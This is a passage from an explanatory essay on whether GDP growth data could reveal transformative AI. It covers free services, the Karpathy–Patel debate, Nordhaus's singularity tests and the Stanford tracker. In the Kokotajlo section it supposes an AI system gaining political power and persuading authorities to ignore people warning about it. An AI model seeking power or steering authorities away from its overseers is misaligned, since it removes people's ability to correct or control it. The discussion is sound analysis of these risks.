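GDP also omits most of the value of free services. According to a survey-based estimate in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), social media was worth more than $1 trillion a year to American users but added about $36 billion to GDP through advertising. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses such figures to explain why computers have not raised measured growth.

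The omission is too small to explain much. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American GDP in 2019. If the benefit built up over 15 years, counting it would have raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. To make growth of 9 percent look like 3 percent for a decade, uncounted benefits would have to reach about three quarters of measured GDP. AI could conceivably provide that much, for instance through free medical advice and tutoring better than any sold today, but that would far exceed the uncounted benefits of free services so far.

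The essay suggests a simpler reason for the missing growth, which is that people value each improvement in computing less than the last. It also considers whether AI could make leisure so attractive that people work less. Some economists think better video games have already had this effect on young men. GDP could then fall while people enjoyed themselves more. Governments can't tax enjoyment, so this would matter to those that hope AI will pay off their debts.

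### AGI that blends into the trend

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, expects growth to stay at about 2 percent with AGI. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP data and could not find them. He argued that each technology spread so gradually (the first iPhone had no app store) that its effects merged into the same steady growth.

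Karpathy expects AI to spread the same way. A call center might give AI 80 percent of its calls and keep people to supervise and handle the rest. Karpathy learned from working on self-driving cars that raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent takes about as much work as reaching 90 percent did, and that reaching 99.9 percent takes as much again.

Patel objected that AGI differs from earlier inventions because it is labor, and the economy is short of labor. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades when they had many capable people and little capital. He also argued that AGI could raise the growth rate even if it arrived gradually, since the Industrial Revolution raised growth tenfold without any single magical invention. Karpathy replied that computers were also labor when they took over people's calculations, and that the growth rate had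 not changed, but he was open to being convinced.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* objects that this position partly denies the premise of AGI. The objection is fair, because Karpathy predicts AI that does some jobs, fails at others and improves slowly. Such AI would leave growth on its existing trend. If growth stayed at 2 percent for that reason, it would show that AGI was taking a long time to arrive, but little about an economy that had it.

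A technology can also affect growth even if the growth rate stays steady. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had stopped taking over new tasks. AI could similarly keep growth at 2 percent as older sources of growth fade.

### Decisive events before growth speeds up

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo gives a different reason for not relying on GDP. He thinks the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come before faster growth. More capable AI would cause both, but they might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays.

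Accelerating the world economy takes cheap AI, new factories and millions of adopters, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain political power. It might not even need to seize anything if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the people warning about it. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the market. Or AI research might move so fast that a dangerous system appeared before firms had put its harmless predecessors to use.

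Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up noticeably until much later. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already fast by then. The UK's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, several times the usual rate in earlier history. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than he had thought, and that growth in the leading countries is a better guide than world growth.

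Christiano also expects AI to affect the economy before the point of no return. He argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and already useful, so weaker AI should transform much of the economy before the most powerful kind exists. AI products also take less time to develop than most earlier products, which leaves time to deploy one generation before a much better one arrives. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. Who is right depends largely on whether AI companies release their systems and how quickly other firms use them. In either case, growth below 9 percent would be poor evidence that nothing decisive had happened.

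### A test based on quarterly growth

A simple statistical model can at least show when American growth has left its usual range. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a model to quarterly growth from late 2020 through 2025, predicting each quarter's growth from the previous two. It then calculated the range in which growth should fall 99 percent of the time through the end of 2027. Quarterly growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would be well outside this range, while a rate of 5 percent would be inside it.

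This test could support Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, but not the forecast by an OpenAI employee known as Roon that growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027, because ordinary fluctuations could also produce growth above 5 percent.

The range is based on only about 20 quarters, which exclude the worst of the pandemic and contain few large shocks. Earlier, in the second quarter of 1978, American output grew at an annual rate of about 16 percent, but no lasting acceleration followed. A single quarter at 10 percent would therefore be a reason to look for a cause, but a year or two at that rate would be much stronger evidence of a change.

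### Signs of automation in other data

Other economic data could help identify the cause. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017, published in a journal in 2021) proposes six tests. They come from a growth model in which information technology improves rapidly and can easily replace labor, so a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. In one simulation, capital earns about 80 percent of all income when growth passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

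The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated three of the tests and added others.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | unclear | not included |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but would reach 80% only around 2100 | strong evidence |
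| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no | not included |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | yes, but the singularity is over a century away | mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | no | not included |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss improvements in computers and software. If they did, measured productivity should rise unusually fast in the industries that use this technology, but Nordhaus found no broad pattern like this. Stanford's researchers dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio could rise or fall. It could rise because firms might build data centers long before these raise output much. But in a fully automated economy with improving machines, the ratio would fall because each unit of capital would produce more.

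Six of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker were neutral in July 2026, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw no decisive evidence. Output growth, productivity growth and total energy use were neutral. Electricity generation gave mild evidence, as did real interest rates, which had been neutral in an earlier version of the tracker.

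The two strong ratings are less striking than they seem, because the method compares recent data with each series' 2010 level. A series that only continues its earlier rise can therefore count as strong evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock were both rising long before modern AI. A sharp acceleration in either would be more informative than another decade of the old trend.

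One of the new indicators traces each dollar spent on a product back through its supply chain. When someone buys a cup of coffee, part of the money pays the barista and part goes to the café's owners. The rest goes to suppliers, who pay workers, owners and their own suppliers. The product's network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of the dollar that ends up with owners of capital across the whole chain. If this share reached 100 percent for computer chips, machines could make chips, and everything needed to make them, without human work.

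Such a closed loop in one industry could give early warning of the machine-driven growth that Binder describes, before that growth spread to the whole economy. There is no sign of one so far. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell put the share for American semiconductors at about half, where it has long been. But the detailed data come out only every five years, and other countries may automate first.

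Trammell compares most of Nordhaus's tests to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The tests would work reasonably well if automation spread through the economy over many years, but they would detect an explosion late if it began in AI software and reached factories only later. Measurements inside AI companies, such as METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, would be more likely to detect it early.
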